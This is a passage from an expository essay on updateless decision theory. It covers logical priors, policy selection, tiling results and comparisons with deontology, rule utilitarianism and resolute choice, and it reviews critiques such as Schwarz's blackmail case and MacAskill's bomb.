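The idea of choosing a program comes from UDT2, another proposal of Dai's, which selects the next program to run instead of the value to return. To see why this is needed, imagine a bet that wins $12 if the digit is even and loses $10 if it is odd. The table compares programs for the bet and for the mugging, assuming that the two theories count equally:

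| Problem | Program | Digit even | Digit odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Compute the digit and refuse if it is even | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet | Accept | $12 | −$10 | $1 |
| Bet | Compute the digit and accept if it is even | $12 | $0 | $6 |

An agent that could only output "accept" or "refuse" would accept the bet without looking at the digit, because accepting is worth $1 on average. UDT1.5 can instead choose a program that computes the digit and accepts only if it is even. In the theory where the digit is even, it is easy to prove that a correct computation gives an even result and that the program therefore accepts. In the other theory, it is just as easy to prove that the program refuses. The agent values this program at $6 and runs it, and the program then computes the real digit.

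In the mugging, a program that acts on the digit refuses when the digit is even, so Omega doesn't reward it when the digit is odd. The agent runs the program that pays, even if it has time to prove that the digit is even, because a proof doesn't change the weights from step 1.

The averages in the table depend on the relevant proofs being about equally long in both theories. UDT1.5 pools the proofs, so a payoff with a longer proof gets less weight. If each extra bit halves a proof's weight, and the proof of the $10,000 payoff is seven bits longer than the proof of the $100 loss, the payoff gets a probability of only 1/129, and paying has a negative expected value. Slepnev claimed only that the algorithm gives the right answers with a suitable prior.

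### When the agent can outcompute the predictor

Acting on a proof can also cost an agent money when there is no coin. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed "agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms. The predictor can't run the agent program, but it can prove what the program will do. The agent can run the predictor, so it learns the prediction, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

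*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves that a proof-searching agent can fail in this way, and that it succeeds if the agent and the predictor swap formal systems. The two systems are Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills box B only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

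Suppose the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves that the predictor fills box B exactly when the agent takes one box, because Peano arithmetic proves nothing false and can verify any computation that finishes. The agent finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000, but it does find a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills box B.

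Now let the predictor search ZFC proofs up to the length limit and the agent search all proofs in Peano arithmetic:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove how it ends by tracing every step.
2. If the predictor fills box B, Peano arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves box B empty, Peano arithmetic proves that taking both yields $1,000. It proves nothing better for either action, so the agent again takes both.
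4. ZFC has short proofs of all this. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves box B empty.

A commenter noted that the agent's system can't prove the predictor's system consistent, and that one could argue such an agent is right to take both boxes. The same commenter worried that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing, without also proving that it yields a million. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, someone else called the predictor's stronger axioms an unfair advantage, but a simple program that always takes one box would get the million from this predictor.

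### Deciding before thinking too much

An agent could avoid this trap by choosing a policy before it works out what the predictor has done. Demski made the idea precise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), using a logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements whose prices improve day by day. Suppose the agent has time to run the market up to day n. It first stops at a much earlier day, f(n), and uses that day's prices to estimate how well various policies would do. Each policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the best estimate, runs the market to day n, and gives the later prices to that policy.

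In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by day f(n). On that day the digit still looks like a fair coin, and a policy of paying has the higher expected value.

In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the predictor has less time than the agent but enough to reproduce the market up to day f(n), so it can work out which policy the agent selects and respond to it. The agent's early beliefs don't yet include the prediction, so it expects the predictor to fill box B if its policy is to take only that box, and it selects that policy. If the predictor fills box B whenever the agent is at least 95 percent likely to take only that box, the agent can gain nearly $50 more on average by taking both boxes almost 5 percent of the time. If the amount in box B grows in proportion to the predictor's confidence, the best policy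 is to take only box B every time.

Demski applied the method to an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers. The creator reads the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it would prefer planting them to never having existed. An agent that selects its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant the flowers. If it already knows from its axioms or sense data that it exists, it won't see any reason to plant them.

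Selecting a policy early also makes conditioning safer. On day f(n) the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so its beliefs about each policy aren't distorted by proofs about its own action. Demski suggests that there may be no single correct account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, only a series of views of the problem after different amounts of thinking, some of which have most of the features we want.

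Demski calls the whole approach "just a dirty trick", and he has no principled way to choose the f it needs. If f(n) grows quickly, the early market may already have computed the digit or the prediction. If it grows slowly, the agent pays in muggings that use easier logical coins, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies because its early beliefs are close to nonsense. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays in these muggings must take crazier possibilities seriously.

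In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Demski preferred to look for a method that fits human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much might hand control to beings that we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide about them immediately. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognize a mugging.

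If Demski's proof sketch is right, no choice of f gets the agent across the troll's bridge, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market eventually finds the proof that crossing ends in an explosion. Christiano doubted the argument and wanted to see what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial money badly wanted to cross. The method also fixes the policy permanently, so an agent that later thinks of a better way to choose policies can use it only if its existing policy allows it.

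### A prior that learns from proofs without changing

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* tried to keep the prior fixed while letting the agent benefit from its proofs. Demski wanted the agent to behave like an ordinary learner unless worlds with different mathematics affected its own world. This requires a prior that contains beliefs about proofs as well as the statements they prove.

Let S be a set of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as the ten sentences about the value of one digit of pi. Before the agent proves that exactly one is true, its probabilities for the sentences in S may not add up to 1. A prior has a naturalistic logical update if, for every such S, conditioning on "it is provable that exactly one sentence in S is true" makes these probabilities add up to 1. The agent thus treats the appearance of a proof as evidence in the same way whether the proof comes from its own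 theorem prover or from another computer running the same logic.

When an agent with this prior evaluates a policy, the worlds where the theorem is provable contribute what an agent that had updated on the theorem would calculate. If nobody in other worlds simulates or rewards the choices made in those worlds, the two agents should choose nearly the same actions. In the mugging, Omega links the worlds, so the agent that hasn't updated can still choose to pay.

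Demski shows that such a prior exists and is computable. The construction generates random theories as Demski's 2012 prior does, but to stay computable it checks only for contradictions that follow from propositional logic and a decidable logic of provability. That logic includes the principle that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Without this principle, a theory could contain both the claim that a statement is provable and the statement's negation, so the agent would learn little about whether a statement is true from finding out that it has a proof.

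Slepnev was suspicious of conditioning on a statement's provability when one could condition on the statement itself. Demski replied that an updateless agent wouldn't endorse a rule that made it believe whatever its later self proved, and would remove the rule if it could. Demski didn't show that the construction's probabilities become consistent in the long run, and the prior's probability for a statement doesn't fall after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof.

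In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the general difficulty as a change in what the agent cares about. An agent that is unsure whether a digit is even or odd trades off gains in worlds where it is even against gains in worlds where it is odd. Once the agent computes the digit and drops half of those worlds, it makes different trade-offs, as though someone had edited its goals. Its earlier self has a reason to prevent this. A thin logical prior would remove the conflict. It would contain enough to predict the consequences of policies, and calculating it more precisely would never add mathematical facts to it. The agent could still condition it on the results of computations.

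A logical inductor isn't thin in this sense. Its traders compute for longer each day and bet on what they find, so the price of "this binary digit of pi is 1" moves from about one half to nearly 0 or 1 without the agent deciding to condition on the digit. The agent also can't reliably recover the earlier prices. If a computation has already returned 0, a later market gives no sensible estimate of what the market would have believed had the result been 1. This is a serious obstacle to building an updateless agent on a logical inductor, because the agent can't separate what the market has learned from the beliefs it started with. A commenter added that some traders might pursue goals of their own and deliberately predict badly to influence the agent.

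Benson-Tilsen contrasts a thin prior with a small prior, which is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to choose what to run next. UDT2 and Demski's early policy selection are close to using a small prior. Such an agent is probably stable, but only because it does whatever looked best at one moment, and we can infer little about its behavior from that. Benson-Tilsen also allows that the question of which thin prior is good may have no purely mathematical answer, because it may depend partly on human judgment.

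### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

The argument for a logical prior assumes that a good agent wouldn't want to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when this is true of updateless agents. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them, and they sketch proofs of three results.

An agent using UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment rewards only outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so has the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation has settled every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want results for agents that can't predict exactly what their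 later selves will do. The UDT1.01 series of 2024 also treats UDT1.1 as unrealistic, because the agent would have to compare too many policies.

UDT1 chooses one action at a time, which makes it more realistic but exposes it to the coordination failures of the two numbered copies. An agent that foresees such a failure has a good reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. The second result rules out these failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would take. UDT1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this follows almost directly from the assumption.

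The third result makes the agent reason about its later choices. Each self-modification may change only one other action and can't set off further changes. Suppose the agent considers a modification now that would force it to do b later. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Modifying itself has the same expected utility as only appearing to do so now and then doing b anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair of actions, one now and one later.
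3. The agent knows that it will choose its later action by the UDT1 rule, and it expects that rule to pick the later half of the best pair.
4. So by choosing the best action now without modifying itself, it can expect to do at least as well.

The agent doesn't need to know which action it will take later, but step 3 requires its estimate of that action's value to be at least as high as it would be if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Steps 3 and 4 also require the agent's probabilities to describe the agent's own probabilities, which is hard to arrange without contradictions.

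These theorems don't cover how the agent should treat what it learns by thinking. *Understanding Trust* starts from the fact that a logical inductor's early beliefs are weak, so it is foolish to commit to whatever looks best according to them. The paper uses a modified mugging to show when an updateless agent should act on new evidence. Omega shows the agent some tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and then tosses it once more. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay the agent $100.

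In one version, Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done after the demonstration tosses it actually saw. If p is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying is worth −10p + 100(1 − p), so the agent should pay only if p is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, p is 11/12 and the agent should refuse. In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstration tosses it might have seen. Here even an agent that has seen ten heads should pay, because being willing to pay in that case also earns it money in runs where the demonstrations came out differently.

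An updateless agent uses the evidence when, and only when, Omega does, in line with Dai's conditions for safe updating. If the agent treated what it learns by thinking the same way, a terrible prior would do much less damage.

It isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose counting the agent's complete list of beliefs. In a logical inductor, however, a sentence describing all the current prices is far longer than any sentence the market assigns a price to. Sam Eisenstat has devised a way to assign probabilities to such long sentences so that each day's change in prices counts as a Bayesian update. The agent must still form sensible expectations about what it would do in each state of belief. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto in 2023 specified an updateless agent, but *Understanding Trust* calls it not very good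 and reports that it produced no tiling theorem.

### What ignoring a proof costs

Soto doubts that any general solution exists. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he argued that Demski's two dangers both depend on how much the agent has learned. An agent that has learned too little acts on premature beliefs, and one that has learned too much acts on knowledge it should have ignored. Adding more stages of selection, as Ngo had suggested, protects better against harmful knowledge but leaves more decisions to beliefs the agent formed before it had thought properly.

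Computing the digit of pi raises the value of the bet by $5, from $1 to $6. In the mugging, acting on the same digit lowers the agent's expected payoff from $4,950 to $0. UDT1.5 gets both right because its programmer has given it a sensible prior and a description of each problem. An agent that has to find out for itself which facts are useful and which are harmful may, in doing so, learn the facts it should have ignored. According to Soto, it can avoid this only if it happened to start with the right prior. He agreed with Demski that one has to look at the priors people actually have and the situations agents actually meet, since no theorem will give the right moment to stop learning for every environment.

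## Comparison with deontology, rule utilitarianism and resolute choice

An agent that has seen Omega's coin land heads and still hands over $100 is acting on probabilities it no longer believes. People do something similar when they keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. In 2010 Tyrrell McAllister, who also wrote the formal note on Dai's procedure, suggested thinking of the updateless agent as a deontologist, someone who judges an act by whether it follows a rule or duty rather than by its results.

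### An agent that only wants to act rightly

McAllister began with the person who builds the agent. A builder who will receive the agent's winnings has an ordinary expected-utility reason, before the toss, to write a program that pays. That reason doesn't explain what the agent could be thinking when it gives up the money and knows that it will get nothing back. McAllister described three ways to imagine this:

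- All possible worlds are equally real to the agent. It acts in all of them at once, and sometimes makes one world worse to improve another.
- The agent thinks that only one world is actual, but it goes on caring about the merely possible ones as much as it did at the start. After paying, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in a world that never came about.
- The agent thinks that only one world is actual and cares about no other. All it wants in that world is to perform the act that scores highest on a fixed act-evaluating function, which its builder gave it.

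McAllister thought that Dai probably held the first view, and argued for the last. On this deontological reading, the probabilities in the function were once the builder's beliefs, but for the agent they are only numbers in a formula that defines the right act. The agent can calculate what would have happened on tails without believing that world exists. It pays because it wants only to do the right thing, and the formula defines paying as right.

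If so, nobody can really mug this agent. Yudkowsky described a "true" Prisoner's Dilemma, whose payoffs include everything the players care about, not just their selfish interests. McAllister modeled a True Counterfactual Mugging on it, in which Omega asks the agent to give up utility instead of dollars. The agent can't do this, because whatever it does maximizes its utility. One reader objected that this makes the agent's choice correct by definition. The meaning of "utility" has also changed, since by the builder's measure the agent is still $100 poorer and has gained only the satisfaction of having acted rightly.

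McAllister meant this only as a way of making sense of the agent. He compared it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains an organism's behaviour by treating the organism as if it had beliefs and desires. After criticism from Nesov, McAllister added that the reading works only if the utility function is a weighted sum over worlds, because Dai's more general functions may contain no separate probabilities to reinterpret.

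Several readers doubted that the reading explained anything. One pointed out that it fits any agent, since a program that always takes the first option offered could also be said to care only about doing that. McAllister answered by distinguishing the builder's goals from the goals the agent regards as its own. Presumably an agent that updates needs no special explanation, because its acts serve its goals according to its current beliefs.

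Another reader complained that McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and called whatever came out right. This matters because the box contains the mathematical intuition module, which the agent uses to estimate how Omega's prediction depends on the agent's output. If the estimate is wrong, an updateless agent can fail to do what is right by its own standard, whereas someone who follows the rule "pay when asked" only has to recognize a request. The module's probabilities therefore have to be accurate, even if the weights on environment programs are no longer beliefs.

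The deontological reading has an advantage when the coin is a digit of pi. An agent with a logical prior still gives weight to worlds where the digit is odd after proving that it is even. As one reader noted, such worlds don't exist even in Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures, so the agent can hardly be acting in them. The deontological reading avoids this problem because a formula can contain a term for an impossible world.

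### If everyone did the same

One critic thought McAllister's agent looked more like a rule utilitarian than a deontologist, since its function needn't mention rights or duties. Another contributor to LessWrong asked, half seriously, whether Immanuel Kant had been using updateless decision theory. Kant's test is whether you could will that everyone act as you do. If everyone borrowed money with no intention of repaying it, nobody would lend, and the false promise would get the borrower nothing. An updateless agent similarly chooses for every program that runs the same algorithm.

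The contributor conceded that no human runs this algorithm, so choosing for all its instances isn't choosing for humanity. Kant also held that lying is always wrong, while an updateless agent would lie whenever that was part of the best policy. According to another reader's summary of Drescher's view, one can defend Kant's rule on self-interested grounds by counting what a choice implies about similar choosers as well as what it causes.

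In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) borrows A. K. Stout's distinction between two uses of "suppose everyone did the same". In the causal use, you should vote because your staying at home might lead others to stay at home. In the hypothetical use, you should vote because it would be bad if nobody did, even if your choice influences no one. An updateless agent instead considers who else stays at home if its own program returns "stay at home". If a thousand voters run that program, all of them stay at home, although none of them influences the others. The remaining voters do whatever they were going to do.

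### Rule worship

Smart mainly argues against what he calls restricted utilitarianism, now usually called rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by their consequences. They look at the consequences of a single act only when two rules conflict or no rule applies. Smart defends what is now called act utilitarianism. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences and use rules only to save time and guard against bias.

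Suppose following a rule gives the best result in 99 percent of cases, and you know for certain that this case is an exception. Smart calls following the rule anyway "superstitious rule-worship". He imagines sailors whose nautical almanac gives the right position 99 percent of the time, but who could also calculate their position exactly from the astronomical data. It would be absurd for a sailor to do the exact calculation, find that it disagreed with the almanac, and still steer by the almanac.

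An updateless agent wouldn't do this. Its policy can be to use the almanac unless the exact calculation is available. If the agent can recognize an exceptional case and nothing else depends on how it handles that case, the best policy makes the exception.

Smart also asks why an act should gain anything from belonging to a class of acts that usually turn out well. One might as well pick a cricketer for Australia because all his brothers have played. But the updateless case for paying Omega rests on the fact that Omega's action on tails depends on what the agent program returns on the input "heads", not on a resemblance to other, more successful payments. An act utilitarian can still object that the benefit occurs in a run that the agent knows isn't happening.

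In one passage, Smart himself reasons much as an updateless agent would. The authorities have banned watering gardens during a drought, and a gardener wonders whether to water some flowers in secret, thinking that so little water would make no difference. Smart answers that in a society of act utilitarians, if watering were rational for one gardener, it would be rational for the others too, so it is rational for none. He treats one gardener's conclusion as settling everyone's, although no gardener affects what another decides.

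Smart's next example shows how choosing a whole policy can help. Four act utilitarians drive towards a crossroads that has no traffic rules. If exactly one goes on, humanity gains m points. If two or more go on, they crash, and humanity loses n points for each of them. Smart expects them all to stop, for a total of zero, because none can be sure that the other three will. Four copies of a UDT1.1 agent could gain the m points by comparing policies and choosing one such as "go if you come from the north, otherwise stop".

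William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes rule consequentialism as direct about rules and indirect about acts. Rule consequentialism evaluates rules by their consequences, and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. UDT1.1 similarly evaluates policies directly, and single outputs by whether they conform to the best policy. Dai's original procedure evaluates outputs directly. Agents using either procedure pay in counterfactual mugging because they keep their original weights.

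Rule utilitarians may also have a more practical reason to pay, which is that a rule of paying can benefit real people. If Omega plays with 1,000 people who all follow this rule, about 500 lose $100 each and about 500 receive $10,000 each, for a net gain of about $4,950,000. The updateless agent pays even if Omega plays only once and nobody receives anything.

### Dispositions and plans

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to justify a rule of cooperation by self-interest alone. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the highest utility. A constrained maximizer keeps to fair cooperative arrangements with people who have the same disposition, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds.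 In the last round, a straightforward maximizer defects, while a constrained maximizer cooperates if it expects its partner to be one too.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because people who have it do best. Second, once you have it, it is rational to act on it towards people who share it. Someone with this disposition, a "constrained maximizer", gives something up in particular choices but gets more opportunities to cooperate, because others are willing to deal with them. This works only if others can recognize the disposition. Gauthier's cooperators have to judge from character whether someone will cooperate with them, whereas FairBot establishes this by proof. Gauthier had given up this account by 2013.

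Edward McClennen approached the problem through plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices in which each choice seems to serve your concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. A sophisticated chooser deals with this by predicting what it will want later and adopting only plans that its later self will carry out. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of McClennen's 1990 book, such a chooser may pay someone to act on its behalf, even though it would do better, whatever happened, by acting for itself.

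A resolute chooser adopts the better plan and carries it out. McClennen therefore rejects separability, the requirement that each later choice be made as though there had been no plan. He thinks resolute people still act on their preferences, because having adopted the plan, they prefer the planned act when the time comes, even if they might have preferred the outcome of another act had they ignored the plan. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) applies the same contrast to whole societies. People who can treat rules only as maxims, much as Smart recommends, have to settle for a second-best outcome that people who treat rules as real constraints can improve on.

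McClennen's resolute chooser isn't updateless. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the chooser must be able to defend a plan both when making it and when acting on it. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a plan to pay passes this test. A driver who is good at predicting people finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert, and will take the hitchhiker to town only in return for $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing more by paying. But someone who planned not to pay would have died in the desert, so the plan to pay still looks good after the rescue. In counterfactual mugging, the plan to pay looks good only until the coin lands heads, after which the agent would be $100 better off with a plan to refuse. Someone who carries out whatever plan once looked best will pay Omega, but McClennen's chooser need not, because the plan must be defensible at both times.

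Gauthier's and McClennen's agents also need to have adopted their disposition or plan in advance. An updateless agent can face Omega without having thought about it before, and work out on the spot which policy was best by its original weights. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is closer to updateless decision theory in this respect, since it says you should do what you would have bound yourself to do.

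The economist Robert Aumann used the term "rule rationality" for following rules learned from experience and evolution instead of working out the best act each time. These rules serve people well in ordinary situations and sometimes badly in strange ones. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people turn down small offers, even from strangers they will never meet again. Aumann argued that they do this because refusing insulting offers benefits them in everyday life, where people remember who gave in. By the same reasoning, most people would probably refuse to give Omega money, because giving money to a stranger on the basis of a story usually turns out badly.

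The table applies each account to counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads:

| Account | What the rule covers | Who selects it, and by what standard | Reconsidered after an observation? | Must the agent work out logical consequences? | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory (UDT1.1) | Every input the agent program might receive | The agent program, by expected utility under its original weights | No | Yes | Yes |
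| Rule utilitarianism | Kinds of act, for everyone | Moral reasoners, by the general welfare that the rule produces | Only if rules conflict or none applies | No, only the effects of people adopting the rule | Yes, if a rule of paying raises total welfare |
| Constrained maximization | Cooperation with similarly disposed people | The individual, by the expected utility of having the disposition | No, but the individual checks whether others share it | No, but it must judge others' dispositions | No, since Omega offers no cooperative arrangement |
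| Resolute choice | One person's choices over time | The individual, by whether the plan is worthwhile both when made and when carried out | The plan must still be defensible | No | Not if the plan must pass the test after heads |
| Rule rationality | Familiar types of situation | Experience and evolution, by how well the rule usually works | Rarely | No | Probably not |

### Not being blackmailed isn't an option

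The most common objection to paying is that an agent that knows it has lost has no reason to pay. Schwarz and MacAskill directed their versions of this objection at functional decision theory. Followers of that theory consider which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Cheating Death in Damascus*).

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay offers to keep quiet for $1, and you are certain that you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

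The objection applies to updateless agents too, but only when the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose the blackmailer threatens exactly those agents it predicts will pay, and its predictions are wrong with probability e. Let R be the cost of ruin in dollars. A policy of refusing costs e × R on average, and a policy of paying costs (1 − e) × $1. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer errs once in a thousand times, refusing costs $1,000 on average and paying costs about $1, so an updateless agent pays. If the blackmailer errs once in a billion times, refusing costs a tenth of a cent on average, so the agent refuses, even in the rare case where it has been threatened by mistake and must accept ruin to save a dollar.

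Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory by pointing to how much utility its followers get. Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on what one compares. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. Over a whole lifetime, purely selfish agents might do better with functional decision theory because they would face less blackmail, but not if someone set out to punish its followers. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

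Schwarz also suggests making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A proud person who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit will refuse for ordinary causal reasons. McAllister's deontologist is an extreme case, since it cares only about choosing the right act. But pride doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes. Schwarz accepts this because such problems almost never occur in worlds like ours.

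A reader on LessWrong replied that you can't assume the blackmail is real, because you might be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and you probably are if you refuse. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Another reader argued that with a perfect predictor, nobody who would refuse ever gets blackmailed, so the bad outcome is impossible. Schwarz had made his predictor fallible to avoid this objection.

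In another of Schwarz's cases, you must decide whether to have a child, and having one would make your life miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. You would rather live miserably than not exist. If the theory recommended against having children, your father might not have had you, so it recommends having a child. An updateless agent reasons the same way if its original weights allow that it might not exist.

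### The bomb

MacAskill's objection starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most. Paying Omega after heads violates this principle.

MacAskill illustrates the principle with two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent that takes it would almost certainly have found it empty.

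An updateless agent may make the same choice. If the simulated agent also sees the bomb and the note, a policy of taking the left box carries a 10^(−24) chance of burning to death, and one of taking the right box costs $100. The left box is better unless the agent counts its death as a loss of more than 10^26 dollars. But MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees, as a reader of his critique pointed out. If it sees an empty left box and no note, the agent can adopt the policy "left if the box looks empty, right if there is a bomb". The predictor then almost always leaves the box empty, and if she makes a mistake, the agent pays $100 and lives.

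Some of MacAskill's other objections apply less directly. One is that no fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. If a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, it might be computing the negative of each answer or the same answer in a different notation. In Dai's examples the environment program is already written out, so nobody has to interpret any symbols. The difficulty returns when someone has to describe the physical world as a program.

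MacAskill thinks functional decision theory answers the question of which decision procedure an agent should have, which is not the question its rivals answer. He prefers to judge acts and characters separately by their expected consequences. One could then say that refusing to pay Omega is the right act, even though being someone who pays is the right character. A similar suggestion is to resolve once and for all to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and to regard paying as loyalty to one's earlier self rather than as a rational choice.

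### Judging the whole situation

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal decision theory that evaluates policies and refuses to condition on some observations. Barnett considers this refusal a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. The hitchhiker's promise to pay is worthless if arriving in town is a good enough reason to break it. But this argument supports keeping assurances that others rely on, so it does not apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent never gave one.

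Demski gave a more general defence in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he wrote that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. The description of the bomb already implies that things could have gone otherwise, and an agent that would take the left box almost never finds a bomb there. Demski therefore judges the agent by its expected utility over all the ways the situation could develop.

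MacAskill objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that you should still choose avocado by your original probabilities. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn. If you originally thought it 60 percent likely that you would prefer avocado, always choosing avocado gets you the sandwich you prefer 60 percent of the time, while choosing after you taste both gets it every time.

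In a later essay on why an agent's decisions should cohere, Demski turns this into a definition of a decision problem as a procedure that takes an agent's way of deciding, consults it in one or more situations, and returns an outcome. The definition shows which agents can face a given problem. In the smoking lesion story, for example, a causal decision theorist always smokes and can know this, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't be accurate for such agents. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticize an agent for its choice if the agent has been misinformed about its situation.

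The case for updatelessness depends partly on how accurate the agent's information has to be. Demski's looser condition lets Omega ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. Under this condition, the best policies are updateless, and the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. A stricter condition requires the agent to have accurate beliefs whenever someone consults it, even inside a prediction. When Omega asks for $100, the agent would then have to allow that it may exist only in Omega's calculation, as in Garrabrant's argument about the digit of pi. It could therefore update on everything it knew and still pay. Demski prefers the looser condition because it seems to cover more problems, but isn't sure that it does.

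A drawback of this defence is that an updateless agent also needs a prior that suits the problem, while causal and evidential decision theorists need only the agent's present beliefs and preferences to give advice. Demski also notes that the philosopher David Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people who are somewhat irrational and know themselves poorly. Such people can face problems that Demski's conditions exclude.

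Demski rejects the compromise of judging acts and policies separately. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, and thinks good advice shouldn't make them work against one another. But he allows that an agent may refuse Omega if its purpose is to do well in whichever world turns out to be real. For that agent, how the coin lands is part of what it values and not just a fact about where it is. Demski hasn't fully worked out this idea.
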